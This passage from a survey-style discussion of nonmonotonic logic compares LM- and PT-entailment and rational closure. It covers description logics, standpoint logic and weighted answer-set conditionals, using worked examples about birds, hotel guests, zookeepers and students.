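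PT′-entailment seems to give the best answer about the shop. Someone who describes what typical closures are like presumably thinks that the shop sometimes closes, and in that case holidays have to be unusual. Booth and colleagues think that LM-entailment and PT-entailment suit different contexts, and they reject PT′-entailment because it satisfies fewer demands than PT-entailment. But the demand that PT′-entailment violates here, Typical Entailment, has the least support, because it requires us to consider seriously a model we have good reason to ignore.

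In their own example about birds, no penguin is a robin, and the most typical birds are neither. A typical penguin is also typical of the birds that do not fly, and a typical robin is typical of those that do. Penguins are therefore possible only if all birds on level 0 fly, and robins only if none do, so no ranked model allows both. There are three lowest models: one with neither, one with only penguins, and one with only robins.

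Under both LM-entailment and PT-entailment, we conclude that birds other than robins are normally not penguins, but not that those birds normally fly. Rational monotonicity then requires us to conclude that non-flying birds other than robins are normally not penguins. We do so under LM-entailment, but only because we also conclude that there are no penguins at all. Under PT-entailment, penguins remain possible, and we do not draw the conclusion that rational monotonicity requires.

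In both examples, LM-entailment preserves rational monotonicity by excluding situations that the knowledge base allows. This is hard to justify as a presumption of typicality, since excluding a situation makes it as atypical as it can be. Comparing models by level would not settle which side of the road is normal either, because level 0 contains only left-driving situations in one model and only right-driving situations in the other.

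### Typical members of a class

Description logics apply typicality to objects instead of whole situations. "Birds normally fly" means that the most typical birds fly, and a ranked model sorts all objects into levels of typicality. Giordano and colleagues added an operator that picks out the typical members of a class. According to Booth and colleagues, the Giordano group based one of its systems of default reasoning on preferential models, where objects can be incomparable, and based later work on rational closure, which requires levels.

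The choice between the two has odd consequences when the objects are of unrelated kinds. Suppose we know only that birds normally fly and that no bird is a tax return. The six rules imply that something that is either a bird or a tax return is normally not a flightless bird. Rational monotonicity then requires us to accept at least one of the following:

- if an object is a bird or a tax return, it is normally a flying bird;
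- if an object is a flightless bird or a tax return, it is normally a tax return.

Rational closure yields the second conclusion. Nothing we know about birds supports either conclusion, and a preferential account lets us reject both. A defender of levels can again call rational closure's answer a harmless convention.

Named individuals can also bring back the visitor's problem. Suppose that hotel guests normally sleep in a bed, but that anyone whose roommate sleeps in the bed does not sleep in one. If Ann and Bob are guests sharing a room, making either of them as typical as possible first makes the other exceptional.

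*Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* reports that DL-Lite, unlike other description logics with rational closure, always has a unique extension. This is partly because DL-Lite can express a rule about everyone who shares a room, but not about everyone who shares a room *with someone who has the bed*. A default conclusion about Ann therefore cannot change what we know about Bob. Rational monotonicity also holds for classes, since one ranked model determines all the default conclusions about them.

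The paper also addresses a gap in how rational closure treats relations. If zookeepers normally look after a bird, and birds normally fly, rational closure for the more expressive description logic ALC does not let us conclude that zookeepers normally look after something that flies, because a typical zookeeper may look after an atypical bird. In DL-Lite, we have to introduce a new relation for looking after a bird, and state that whatever a zookeeper looks after in this way is normally a bird. The things looked after then form a class of their own, and rational closure lets us conclude that they normally fly. If we add that they normally have some property incompatible with flight, rational closure correctly no longer gives that conclusion.

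The rewriting is partly responsible for this. It preserves the meaning of strict rules, but it can change the meaning of defaults. The rewritten default is about typical things that zookeepers look after, which need not be the things that typical zookeepers look after.

### Standpoints and separate orderings

Leisegang and colleagues obtain a single answer in standpoint logic by restricting what a knowledge base can contain. In this logic, a default can hold from a particular standpoint. They treat the standpoint as one more basic proposition, so "from the engineers' standpoint, if a then normally b" becomes (a and engineering) |~ b. They then find the lowest ranked model for the translated defaults and translate it back.

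The method still gives one answer and satisfies rational monotonicity, but the knowledge base may not deny defaults or join them with "or". Rational closure could probably allow denials in the knowledge base, given the result of Booth and Paris. Questions can already include denials, and the answer to "does this default fail?" is yes exactly when the method does not yield the default. As a result, the method concludes that a standpoint leaves a claim open whenever the knowledge base does not rule that out.

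*A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2025) replaces the single ordering with a separate ranking for each of several chosen propositions. Each ranking orders the solutions of a program, which may have many. The same solution can be typical for a student and atypical for an employee. The user gives each default a positive or negative weight, and a solution's score for "student" is the total weight of the properties of students that it has.

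In the example, being young adds 90 to the score for "student", having classes adds 80, and having a boss subtracts 80. For "employee", being young subtracts 50, having classes subtracts 70, and having a boss adds 100. A young employed student who has classes but no boss scores 170 as a student and −120 as an employee. An older employed student who has a boss but no classes scores −80 as a student and 100 as an employee.

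A program with at least one solution still has exactly one such model, but this is because the user supplies the weights, not because one model is lowest. Rational monotonicity does not hold in general. To score a solution for "student and employee", Alviano and colleagues take the lower of its student and employee scores. Suppose that the only solutions are the two above and a third, in which a young student has classes but no job and no boss. The two young students tie for the highest student score, at 170, and only one of them has a job. So we conclude that students are normally young, and we have no expectation about whether they have jobs. But for "student and employee", the young student with a job scores −120 and the older student scores −80, so we conclude that students with jobs are normally not young.

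The conclusion changes because learning that a student has a job both rules out possibilities and changes the standard for comparing the rest. If we remove the student without a job, we expect students to have jobs, and the same scores then seem to violate cautious monotonicity too. However, Alviano and colleagues state that their conditionals have the properties Kraus and colleagues proposed.
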